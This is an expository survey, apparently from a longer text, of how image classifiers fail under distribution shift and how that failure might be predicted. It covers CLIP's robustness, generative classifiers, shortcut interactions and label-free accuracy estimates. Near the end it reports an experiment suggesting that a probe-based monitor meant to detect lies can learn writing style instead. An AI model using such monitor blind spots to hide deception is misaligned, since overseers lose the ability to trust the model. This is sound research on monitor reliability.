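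Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) tested which features an encoder has in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* They trained the encoder on one domain and fitted two last layers to it, one on the training domain and one on a small amount of data from the new domain. They then tested both in the new domain. The difference between the two scores is the part of the failure that comes from the last layer alone.

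The study compares three ways of training the encoder. Supervised training uses class labels. Self-supervised training teaches the encoder, without labels, to give similar feature vectors to two altered copies of the same image. An autoencoder learns to rebuild the image from its feature vector. The table gives average accuracy in the new domain with the refitted last layer, with the percentage-point gain over the original layer in brackets.

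| Encoder training | Photograph in MNIST-CIFAR | Tumours at a new hospital (Camelyon17) | Satellite images, worst region (FMoW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 51.5% (+0.8) | 86.8% (+7.4) | 35.6% (+6.9) |
| Self-supervised | 86.1% (+34.8) | 89.8% (+8.8) | 29.6% (+7.3) |
| Autoencoder | 79.9% (+29.3) | 86.9% (+31.7) | 22.8% (+7.3) |

The MNIST-CIFAR dataset stacks digits on photographs, and Shah and colleagues' networks did not use the photographs. For the new domain, Shi and colleagues paired digits and photographs at random and tested whether encoders could classify the photograph. The supervised encoder did little better than guessing even with a refitted last layer, so it had no photograph feature that a linear layer could read. The other two encoders had such a feature, but their original last layers did not use it.

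Two differences may explain why a supervised encoder lacks the core feature on MNIST-CIFAR but has it on Waterbirds. In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit predicts every training label, so using the photograph as well could not improve training accuracy. In Waterbirds, the background is misleading for some training images, so using the bird can improve accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues' encoder was also pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird.

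On the realistic datasets, the failure comes partly from the last layer and partly from the features it uses. The supervised network lost 10.9 points at the new hospital, and refitting the last layer recovered 7.4 of them. On the satellite images it lost 44.6 points and recovered only 6.9. Some of the recovered points may not come from core features, because a layer fitted to one new hospital can learn shortcuts specific to that hospital. Random pairing ruled this out in MNIST-CIFAR, but researchers can't randomly pair tumours with hospitals.

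### Where domain generalisation methods fail

Domain generalisation methods train on several domains at once in the hope that the result will work on one they have never seen. Many of them try to make the feature vectors of different domains indistinguishable, on the theory that a last layer fitted to some domains will then suit the rest. They rarely beat ordinary training on realistic data. To find out why, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split a model's error in the new domain into four parts, using four measurements:

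- E₀ is the model's error on its training domains.
- E₁ is the error in the new domain of the best last layer fitted to that domain alone.
- E₂ is the error in the new domain of the best single last layer for all domains together.
- E₃ is the error in the new domain of the model as trained.

The total then splits as

E₃ = E₀ + (E₁ − E₀) + (E₂ − E₁) + (E₃ − E₂)

If E₀ is large, the model never learned its training domains. A large E₁ − E₀ means the encoder does not separate the classes in the new domain. A large E₂ − E₁ means the encoder separates them, but the boundaries between them differ from those in the training domains, so no single last layer suits both. If only E₃ − E₂ is large, a last layer that suits both exists, but training did not produce it.

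Two datasets gave nearly opposite results. In the researchers' version of Colored MNIST, each of three digits has its own colour, and the colours change from domain to domain. The encoders separated the digits almost perfectly within every domain, but the error in a new domain was usually above 80%, worse than guessing. Most methods had made the training domains indistinguishable from one another but left the new domain distinguishable from them. One method penalises any statistical dependence between the features and the domain. When the penalty was strong enough, the error in the new domain fell to 9%, the same as in training. With a still stronger penalty, the features collapsed and even training error rose.

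On the tumour dataset Camelyon17, the main problem for the better models was that the encoder did not separate tumour from healthy tissue at the new hospital. As training went on, the hospitals became harder to tell apart, and the separation between the two tissue classes at unseen hospitals became unreliable. This happened even with ordinary training, which has no penalty for distinguishable domains.

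Galstyan and colleagues therefore froze a network that had learned from ImageNet without labels and trained only a last layer on the tumour images. Error at the test hospital was 7.0% to 8.1%, depending on the training method, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. At the validation hospital, the improvement was smaller, from 16.4% to between 9.7% and 14.7%. The experiment shows that features learned from ordinary photographs can separate tumours at a new hospital better than features learned from tumour images. It does not show how much of the gain comes from freezing, because the two networks also differ in design and in the data they have seen.

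### The accuracy line and effective robustness

If broad experience gives an encoder better features, a model with broader experience should lose less accuracy under shift. Raw accuracy is a poor way to check this, because a better model usually scores higher on both the original and the shifted data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared many models on ImageNet and on shifted versions of it. When each model's accuracy under shift is plotted against its accuracy on ImageNet, most points lie close to a line, which is straight if both axes use log-odds instead of percentages.

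Effective robustness is a model's height above this line:

ρ = a_shift − β(a_in)

where a_in and a_shift are the model's two accuracies and β(a_in) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. Suppose that the shift lowers the log-odds of a typical model by 1. A model with 80% in-domain accuracy should then score 59.5% on the shifted images, and a model with 90% should score 76.8%. A model that scores 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of 10.5 points. One that scores 90% and 76.8% has none, although it is the better choice for the shifted images. (Shi and colleagues use the term differently, for the plain drop from in-domain to shifted accuracy.)

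*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) shows how large the effect can be. It compares ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with SigLIP2, a recent vision-language model trained, like CLIP, on images and text. The two are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 82.4% and 82.1%, but SigLIP2 is far more accurate on two other datasets. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, ConvNeXt scores 33.9% and SigLIP2 85.6%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and in odd places, they score 25.7% and 60.7%.

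### Why is CLIP robust?

CLIP was the first well-known model to be much more accurate under distribution shift than other models with similar ImageNet accuracy, but it differed from earlier models in many ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its diversity, language in training, language at test time, and the training objective. To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original captions of many ImageNet photographs and trained models on the image-caption pairs. They concluded that the diversity of the training data was the main cause and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

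Diverse training data might help by teaching the encoder more general features, or just by including images like those in the test. For a model trained on thousands of cat sketches, a test sketch of a cat does not come from a new domain. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed images from CLIP's training data until the closest remaining matches to the test images were no closer than ImageNet's, then retrained CLIP. Performance fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies of test images can't fully explain CLIP's performance.

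Removing the training images closest to particular sketches still leaves many other sketches in the training data. In a later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues sorted web images by style and trained CLIP models only on natural photographs. This time the models lost a significant part of their performance on renditions. The two results are compatible because CLIP benefits greatly from training on images in the same style as the test picture, even though it does not need training images that closely resemble the picture itself.

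The usual tests may make CLIP look more robust than it is, because researchers designed many of them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that such models got wrong. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, instead built the CounterAnimals dataset from backgrounds on which CLIP did badly. They found that these unusual backgrounds hurt CLIP models more than ImageNet models, but choosing backgrounds this way tilts the comparison against CLIP. And as Rubinstein and colleagues found, more than half of CLIP's 15-point drop on this dataset remained when the animals stood on plain grey.

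SigLIP2, a vision-language model from 2025, does better, but not by much. Janouskova and colleagues report that its accuracy falls 9.5 points, from 92.0% on common backgrounds to 82.4% on rare ones, while ConvNeXt's falls 15.6 points, from 87.3% to 71.6%. Part of this difference is expected from the accuracy line. The shift lowers ConvNeXt's log-odds by almost exactly 1, and the same reduction would take SigLIP2 from 92.0% to 80.8%. SigLIP2's effective robustness to rare backgrounds is therefore only 1.6 points, on a rough calculation that assumes a slope of 1 from a single model.

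By contrast, its lead on renditions is more than 50 points. This difference fits the later of Mayilvahanan's two studies. The web has many drawings of animals, so a model trained on it learns that a drawn cat is a cat. But polar bears mostly stand on snow in web images too, and collecting more pages will not change that. The 2026 tests on ImageNet-OOC1k are consistent with this, since CLIP models lost accuracy with mismatched backgrounds at about the same rate as other classifiers.

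An odder correlation also persists in web-scale data. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the names and contacts of carton factories. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. CLIP's overall accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 12. They also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a public collection of web images used to train other CLIP models.

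### Generative classifiers

Changing the training objective is an alternative to collecting more data. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, and can stop learning once a shortcut, such as the grass in photos of cows, gives confident answers. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the whole image given the label, so it has to account for the cow as well as the grass. To classify an image, it uses Bayes' rule and picks the label with the highest p(x | y)p(y).

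In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built generative classifiers from current image and text generators. Their image model is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. To decide whether a picture shows a cow or a camel, they add noise to it and have the network estimate that noise twice, once given the label "cow" and once given the label "camel". They repeat this several times and choose the label with the smaller average error. Their text model predicts a comment word by word after a marker for each possible label, and they choose the label that makes the comment most probable.

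Every model was trained from scratch and tuned only on in-domain data, without labels for the spurious cue. In the table, shifted accuracy means accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, in-domain | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, in-domain | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
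| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers also beat three methods designed to counter shortcuts, though they beat one of them by only half a point on CelebA. Only part of the improvement is effective robustness. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative models do better in both domains but lie on the same line as the ordinary ones. They are above the line on CelebA and CivilComments, and perhaps on Camelyon17, where the results are noisy.

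To test whether the training objective was responsible, Li, Kumar and Pathak trained one text model in three ways on CivilComments. Predicting only the label gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. Predicting the words first and then the label gave 35.4%, so learning to model text did not help by itself. Predicting the words given the label, as a generative classifier does, gave 61.4%. In the ordinary classifier, the gradients from majority examples, where the shortcut works, soon vanished. In the generative classifier, they stayed about as strong as those from minority examples.

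The Waterbirds baseline is low because the ordinary network was trained from scratch. Janouskova and colleagues report 88.5% accuracy for a ResNet-50 on the worst group of a corrected version of the dataset, higher than the generative classifier's 79.4%. An ordinary classifier may therefore be the better option where a good encoder is available. It also needs much less computation than a diffusion classifier, which has to process each image many times for every possible label.

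Generative classifiers are also limited in principle, because one that learned the cow and camel data perfectly would, by Bayes' rule, give the same answers as the best ordinary classifier and follow the background whenever the cues conflicted. A generative classifier can help only where the core cue is more reliable and ordinary training neglects it. A toy experiment by Li, Kumar and Pathak suggests that it may not help even then. With a core cue that separated the classes almost perfectly and a spurious cue that was right 90% of the time, their linear generative classifier nearly ignored the spurious cue after 16 examples. When they made the core cue four times as variable, so that on its own it would be right about 95% of the time, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one both in-domain and under shift.

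### Recognising the object and its context separately

Scene context is often useful, so a method that removes it completely loses some correct answers. Janouskova and colleagues instead run the same classifier on both the object and the whole picture, then choose between the two labels. An object detector, OWLv2, proposes boxes that might contain the main object, without naming it, and gives each box k a score w_k for how object-like it looks. The classifier labels each crop with confidence p_k, and the method selects the crop with the highest product w_k·p_k. The whole picture is scored w₁·p_F, where w₁ is the highest box score and p_F is the classifier's confidence in its label for the whole picture. The method keeps the label with the higher score.

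Suppose one box has a score of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.5, and another has a score of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.9. The products are 0.30 and 0.36, so the second crop is selected. If the classifier's confidence on the whole picture is 0.55, the whole picture's product is 0.33, which is lower than 0.36, so the crop's answer is used.

On ImageNet, using crops alone lowers SigLIP2's accuracy from 82.1% to 77.2%, while the combined method raises it to 82.4%. The combined method also raises its accuracy on the rare backgrounds of CounterAnimals from 82.4% to 84.3%. ConvNeXt gains more, going from 25.7% to 37.9% on ObjectNet, but cropping the centre of every picture gives 37.5%, so nearly all of this gain may come from enlarging the object. Crop placement matters more on ImageNet-A, where the combined method raises accuracy from 10.4% to 25.6% and a centre crop raises it only to 13.8%.

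The method does less well when the context is thoroughly misleading. In Spawrious, a synthetic dataset, each dog breed has one background in training and a different one in the test. ConvNeXt scores 37.9% on whole pictures, 94.3% when trained and tested on crops, and 83.0% with the combined method, which still relies on the background too often. Context does help identify fungi, because species grow in particular surroundings. Cropping lowers accuracy on fungi from 47.6% to 45.0%, while the combined method raises it to 48.2%. How useful the context is depends on the domain, and confidence scores indicate this only roughly.

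### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Developers can also alter the context during training, by pasting objects onto new backgrounds or changing the texture of an image, so that the background or texture stops predicting the class. This works best for the cue they target. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to test what happens to other cues. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture has a city or country background and a second object, such as a fireplug or a cow. In training, each of these two cues matches the car's class 95% of the time, independently of the other.

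The table shows how many points of accuracy each model loses, compared with its average on the training mix, when one or both cues are misleading.

| Training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Last-layer retraining, both cues labelled | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Last-layer retraining, only background labelled | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
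| Group DRO, only background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Equal-sized groups, only object labelled | 60.2 | −2.5 (a gain) | 62.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With ordinary training, accuracy is 28.4% when both cues mislead, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. This loss is much larger than the sum of the losses from the separate cues, which is only 26.5 points, because each cue contributes 2.94 to the log-odds. If only one cue is misleading, the other cancels it and the car's shape determines the prediction, but if both are, the shape has to outweigh 5.89. A test that makes one cue misleading at a time can therefore miss most of a model's dependence on context.

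Methods that learn to ignore one labelled cue lose more accuracy when the other misleads. Li, Evtimov and colleagues conclude that removing one shortcut strengthens the rest. The same calculation also allows a milder reading, in which the network gives the object exactly the same weight as before. Once the network ignores the background, the background can no longer cancel a misleading object, so the loss from the object grows. The row for equal-sized groups fits this reading well, because that network ignores the object and loses about as much when only the background misleads as when both cues do. Either way, the model becomes less reliable when the remaining shortcut misleads, though it may have learned nothing new about cows or fireplugs.

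Last-layer retraining still leaves a loss of 45.2 points, even with labels for both cues. Only 0.25% of the training pictures have two misleading cues, so a balanced set has few examples, and the encoder may have learned too little about the shape of cars.

On ImageNet, retraining the last layer with altered textures or backgrounds raised the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 points to 36, but with 50 validation images per class, this is a difference of three images. The results for SWAG, an image model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, are more convincing. With a new last layer for ImageNet, SWAG did much better on renditions than an ImageNet-trained network of the same design, but its background gap was 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the other network.

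Li, Evtimov and colleagues propose their own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration. Another small classifier predicts which kind of shift an image shows, and this prediction determines how much weight each layer's answer gets. On UrbanCars, the method nearly removes all three losses. On ImageNet, it cuts the overall watermark loss from 25.4 points to 6.2, but accuracy still drops by 61 points on pictures with altered textures. The method also requires the developer to know what the shortcuts are, and nobody had listed Chinese watermarks as a shortcut before someone examined the carton images.

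### Infrared images of tissue

Broad pretraining helps least with subjects that its data hardly cover. BioCLIP, a vision-language model specialised in biology, identifies 18.6% of fungi in the test by Janouskova and colleagues, while the much smaller ConvNeXt, trained on the fungi, identifies 47.6%. The problem is greater with data from scientific instruments, which measure things that ordinary photographs don't record.

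*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) studied tumour detection in prostate tissue. Pathologists normally stain tissue pink and purple and look at it in visible light. An infrared microscope needs no stain. It measures how strongly each point in the tissue absorbs infrared light at ten wavelengths, which depends on the proteins, fats and nucleic acids there. The researchers imaged the same sections both ways, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each kind of image, and tested each model on patients not included in its training data, over 15 random splits.

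The infrared network scored 76.4%, compared with 83.9% for the stained images, even though the infrared network should have had the advantage. Missing information cannot explain the gap. The researchers trained another network to turn infrared images into artificial stained ones, which contain only information from the infrared data, and a classifier trained on these scored 83.2%. The number of channels does not explain the gap either, since compressing ten channels to three did not help.

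The infrared network had learned almost nothing about the structure of the tissue. When Oh and colleagues averaged each image into a single spectrum of ten values and trained again, accuracy fell by less than half a point. The same averaging lowered the stained-image network's accuracy by more than 20 points. They attribute the infrared result to simplicity bias. The average spectrum is easy to learn from and on its own gets 82.6% of training images right, so there is little pressure to learn about shapes. The spectrum is a genuine sign of cancer and gets 76.0% right on new patients, so it is not quite a shortcut in the usual sense. It fails mainly on small tumours, whose signal disappears in the average.

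Standard methods that give more weight to difficult examples, penalise simple features or vary the colours mostly added only 2 to 4 points. Some of these gains may be noise, since the confidence intervals extend 5 points or more on either side. Many of these methods suppress colour, which is often spurious in photographs, but in infrared images the closest equivalent to colour is the chemical evidence. Combining the infrared images with their artificially stained versions did better, at 84.7%.

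These networks had no pretraining, so the study does not directly test whether a broadly pretrained encoder would do better on infrared images. Oh and colleagues doubt it would, citing earlier work in which networks pretrained on photographs favoured visible-light channels over thermal ones when given both. Galstyan and colleagues' frozen encoder had also learned from photographs and transferred well to tumour images, but those images showed stained tissue in visible colours.

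## Can failure in a new domain be predicted in advance?

No training method keeps a category reliable in every domain, so a developer would like to know how well a classifier will do at a new hospital or camera site before relying on it there. The developer could find out by labelling a sample of images from the new site, but labels cost money, and sometimes the site has no data yet. Several methods are meant to estimate performance without labels.

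### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new domain. It applies to tasks with two classes. Let S be the source domain, which supplies the training data, and T the target domain. Let h be a classifier from some family H, such as all linear classifiers on a fixed set of features. Then

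ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the classifier's error in the source domain, which a held-out test measures.

The second term is half of a divergence between the domains. It depends on how often two classifiers from H disagree with each other:

½d(S, T) = max |P_S(h₁ ≠ h₂) − P_T(h₁ ≠ h₂)|

where the maximum is over all pairs h₁ and h₂ in H. If some pair agrees on nearly every source photograph and disagrees on nearly every target photograph, this term is close to 1. It involves only the classifiers' answers, so estimating it takes no labels.

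The third term, λ, is the error of the best joint classifier. It is the lowest sum of source-domain error and target-domain error that any single classifier in H achieves, so it is large if no classifier in H does well in both domains.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint classifier. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*). The rate of disagreement differs between the source and target domains by at most ½d(S, T). In the source domain, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

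In the cow and camel example, the background is right 95% of the time in training and 5% after the swap, while shape is right 90% of the time in both. Suppose H contains only two rules, "follow the background" and "follow the shape". They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens 14% of the time in training and 86% after the swap, so half the divergence is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. The best joint classifier is the shape rule, with λ = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

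| Rule | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 5% | 72% | 20% | 97% | 95% |
| Shape | 10% | 72% | 20% | 102% | 10% |

The bound is nearly exact for the background rule but useless for the shape rule, where it allows any error rate up to 100%. The divergence depends on the whole family H, so the bound includes the same penalty for every classifier in H, whether robust or fragile.

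### Why the bound is rarely usable

Estimating λ requires target labels. In the earlier example, one survey counts deer as adults from twelve months and the other from eighteen. If the photographs have the same distribution in both surveys, the divergence is zero. A classifier that reads age perfectly and is trained on the first survey also has no source error. But if 20% of the photographs show deer between these ages, it will get 20% of the second survey's labels wrong. λ accounts for all of this error, and unlabelled photographs cannot reveal it. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from another domain.

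They illustrated the theory with classifiers that sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative. They treated λ as negligible, which is plausible because words of praise mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. To estimate the divergence, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two domains' reviews apart. If its error rate is e on equal numbers of reviews from each domain, the estimate for half the divergence is 1 − 2e, or 0.8 for a classifier that is right 90% of the time. This is a lower limit on the quantity in the bound, whereas a guarantee needs an upper limit. Even so, with clothing reviews as the target, the distance alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, for books and DVDs.

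The full theorem also has a correction for estimating the divergence from a finite sample:

4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family H is. For the linear classifiers in this experiment, v was 1,601. With 5,500 reviews per domain and δ = 0.05, the correction is about 9.3. Reducing it to 0.1 would take almost 100 million reviews per domain.

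The theory could still help a developer choose between source domains, because sources with a greater estimated distance led to higher error on the clothing reviews.

### Searching for the worst plausible labels

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tighten the bound by considering only the classifier that the developer wants to use. They define the disagreement discrepancy between it and another classifier h′ as

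Δ(h, h′) = P_T(h ≠ h′) − P_S(h ≠ h′)

If h′ always gave the true labels, Δ would equal the rise in error from source to target. Since the true target labels are unknown, the method trains a critic, a second classifier that agrees with h as much as possible on source inputs and disagrees as much as possible on target inputs. The source error plus the critic's Δ is then an upper limit on the target error, provided that the true labels would give a Δ no larger than the critic's. Correcting for sampling error raises this limit by about 2.7 percentage points with 10,000 images from each domain and 95% confidence.

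This condition can fail. In the cow and camel example, the only useful critic for the background rule is the shape rule, with a discrepancy of 0.72. The limit is therefore 77%, well below the true error of 95%, because the critic misclassifies one animal in ten. A critic that classified every animal correctly would give a limit of exactly 95%. In practice, the critics are linear functions of a deep network's features or outputs, a much richer family than two rules. Rosenfeld and Garg report that their limit held in nearly every test, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%, and that the few violations occurred with one type of learned representation.

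They also found that methods for estimating accuracy without labels tend to overestimate it, and by more as true accuracy falls. These estimates are therefore least reliable when the shift lowers accuracy the most.

### Agreement between models

A developer with many models can compare their answers to help predict their accuracy in a new domain. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer in the training domain and in a new one. On many datasets, the two agreement rates followed a straight line when plotted against each other. This line was nearly the same as the one for the models' accuracies, which is used to define effective robustness. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can use it instead of accuracy to fit the line.

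The researchers transform every percentage with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role as log-odds. They fit a slope a and an offset b to the agreement rates,

Φ⁻¹(agreement in T) = a·Φ⁻¹(agreement in S) + b

and then apply the same a and b to a model's accuracy in the training domain. On the satellite images of FMoW, the agreement line has a slope of 0.954 and an offset of −0.121. A model that is 60% accurate in training conditions should therefore be 54.8% accurate on the new images. The line through the true accuracies gives 53.1%. A refined version of the method, which also uses each model's own agreement with the others in the new domain, was off by 1.3 points on average for this dataset.

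On the eight datasets with a strong linear pattern, the refined method's average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 points. It also worked with saved copies of a single network from different stages of training, so a developer doesn't need dozens of separate models. The two lines seem to match only for neural networks. For other classifiers, such as random forests, the agreement and accuracy lines had different slopes and offsets.

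The pattern was weak on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, which test models at new hospitals and new camera sites. The agreement line explained only 23% of the variation on the tumour images and 42% on the wildlife images, and its predictions were off by 5.5 and 5.0 points respectively. Most other label-free methods did worse, although averaging the models' confidence was slightly better on iWildCam. A developer could have seen the poor fit without labels, and so would have had some warning.

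A good fit is less reassuring than it looks, because models can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose every available network classifies images by their background, with a few random exceptions. When the backgrounds are swapped, the networks agree with one another exactly as often as before. The agreement line is perfect, with a slope of 1 and no offset, and it predicts about 95% accuracy for a network that will score about 5%. Baek and colleagues did not see a case this extreme in their benchmarks and do not claim that the pattern is universal, but models trained on the same photographs may well share a shortcut.

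### The geometry of the training classes

When no data from the new domain exists, a prediction must rely on the model and its training domain alone. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, March 2026) compares looking for early signs of failure to using cholesterol as an early indicator of heart disease. The study uses a network's feature vectors. The vectors for all images of one class form a cloud of points.

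To measure how easily a linear classifier could separate the clouds, imagine projecting them at random into fewer and fewer dimensions. N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions in which they remain separable at least half the time. It can be written as

N_crit = P·D / [Ψ(1 + R⁻²)]

where P is the number of classes. D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a cloud varies that matter for telling the classes apart. R is the effective radius, or the spread of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Ψ is the effective utility, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has squeezed the clouds more than separating them requires.

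With R and Ψ fixed, halving D halves N_crit, so a low dimension makes the training classes easier to separate. But Chou and colleagues found that networks with low D and low Ψ did worse on new classes. They trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with many settings, then froze the encoders and fitted new last layers for the classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 only weakly predicted performance on the new classes, while D and Ψ predicted it across several network designs. The researchers suggest that a cloud is low-dimensional because the network relies on few features, which would be consistent with the network having learned a shortcut.

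They then tried the markers on pretrained models from a public library. For each of 20 designs, the library has an older set of weights and a newer one with higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that the set with higher D and higher Ψ would do better, and made no prediction if the differences were too small or pointed in opposite directions. The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), across nine datasets that included flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

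This comparison overstates how well the markers discriminate. In the published results, they selected the older weights for 13 of the 14 designs. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, and the markers were right in only seven more, all from one design. Eight of the 14 designs belong to a single family, RegNet. Other geometric markers, alone or in pairs, scored between 62% and 76%, so these results don't show that D and Ψ are the best choice.

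In these tests, a new domain meant new classes, and the last layer was trained on labels for them. The markers therefore indicate whether an encoder has features that would be useful for other categories, but don't directly show whether its existing cow category will work for cows on a beach. In tests that kept the CIFAR-10 classes but corrupted the images with noise, fog or blur-like pixelation, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a reliable one.

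### Which of two confounded features will a model adopt?

Sometimes a developer knows that two features coincide in the training data and wants to know which one the model will learn. In one experiment on this question with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, every training passage was either computer code with Spanish wording or English prose. The model could sort these by language or by the presence of code. The test passages were Spanish prose and English code, for which the two ways of sorting give opposite answers.

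The margin of a contest is the average log-odds by which the model favours one feature over the other on such test passages. After running contests between pairs drawn from 37 features, the experimenters gave each feature A a single number s_A, its strength, chosen so that

margin(A over B) ≈ s_A − s_B

Each feature has a strength, much like a chess rating, and the difference between two strengths predicts which feature the model will use. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4, the difference of 5 would give a probability of about 0.99 that the model uses language. Strengths fitted without a given pair of features correctly predicted which of the two the model would use 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models (whose weights had all been adjusted to the task) and 96.5% of the time for linear probes.

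For probes, a simple calculation shows why a single number can be enough. Let u_A be the average difference that feature A makes to the model's activations, and u_B the same for B. If A and B always coincide in training, the simplest kind of probe points along u_A + u_B. Its score on a passage with A but not B, measured from the midpoint between the classes, is

(u_A + u_B)·(u_A − u_B)/2 = (‖u_A‖² − ‖u_B‖²)/2

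The probe relies on whichever feature changes the activations more, much as image networks tend to use the more available cue. Activation differences were worse at predicting what fine-tuned models learned, so a rating for probes can't simply be reused for fine-tuning.

Language and odd spellings were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. A monitor meant to detect lies would probably learn style instead if its training examples of lies also shared a style. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved fine-tuned models towards it but hardly affected probes. These results are preliminary, and AI agents wrote much of the code. The ratings also describe pairs of features that coincide perfectly, and probes and fine-tuned models agreed less when the experiment was extended to six features at once. Above all, a feature can't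 be rated until someone suspects it.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs is a different task

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to run the classifier in the new domain and reject inputs unlike its training data. It usually aims to reject inputs that belong to none of the listed categories, such as a boat shown to a bird classifier. This differs from predicting accuracy. A zebra in infrared looks unfamiliar, but the classifier might still label it correctly. A cow on a beach belongs to a listed category and consists of familiar parts, so it may be accepted and mislabeled.

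Ming, Yin and Li, in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined how shortcuts affect detectors of foreign inputs, meaning inputs from outside the training domain. A detector scores each input and accepts it if the score is above a threshold, which they set so that 95% of images from the training domain pass. They then measured the share of foreign inputs that also pass (the false positive rate). They distinguished spurious foreign inputs, which contain the background cue but no object from the classifier's classes, from inputs that contain neither.

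In one study, researchers trained classifiers on Waterbirds and tested them on empty scenes of land and water. When the background matched the bird in 50% of the training images, and so didn't help identify it, 59.9% of the empty scenes were mistaken for familiar inputs. With a 90% match, 74.4% were. This rise is uncertain because the standard deviation over four runs was about 12 points. For pictures of house numbers, which contain neither birds nor the training backgrounds, the rate rose more, from 15.3% to 43.9%, but this result was also noisy. Learning to rely on the background therefore seems to make it harder for a classifier to reject unfamiliar inputs, even those without that background.

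The classifiers labeled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird". The cow and camel calculation shows how this can happen. A classifier that gives a pasture background log-odds of 2.94 in favor of "cow" will assign "cow" a probability of 0.95 when the pasture is empty, and that probability gives a detector no reason to flag the image.

Detectors can also examine the feature vector. The Mahalanobis score is based on the distance from an input's features to the nearest class centre, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. With a 70% match in training, replacing the top probability with this score cut the false positive rate for unrelated images from 47.5% to 0.8%. For empty land and water scenes, the rate fell only from 74.7% to 69.4%. Better scores therefore largely solve the problem for unrelated images such as house numbers, but not for images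 that have a familiar background with the wrong object or no object in it.

### What each method needs

| Method | Needed from the new domain | What it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence bound | Inputs, plus labels to estimate λ | A guarantee, usually too loose to use |
| Critic | Inputs | A guarantee only if the true labels are no worse for the classifier than the critic's |
| Agreement line | Inputs | An estimate that is good where agreement and accuracy follow the same line |
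| Geometry markers | Nothing | A rough ranking of encoders for use with new classes |
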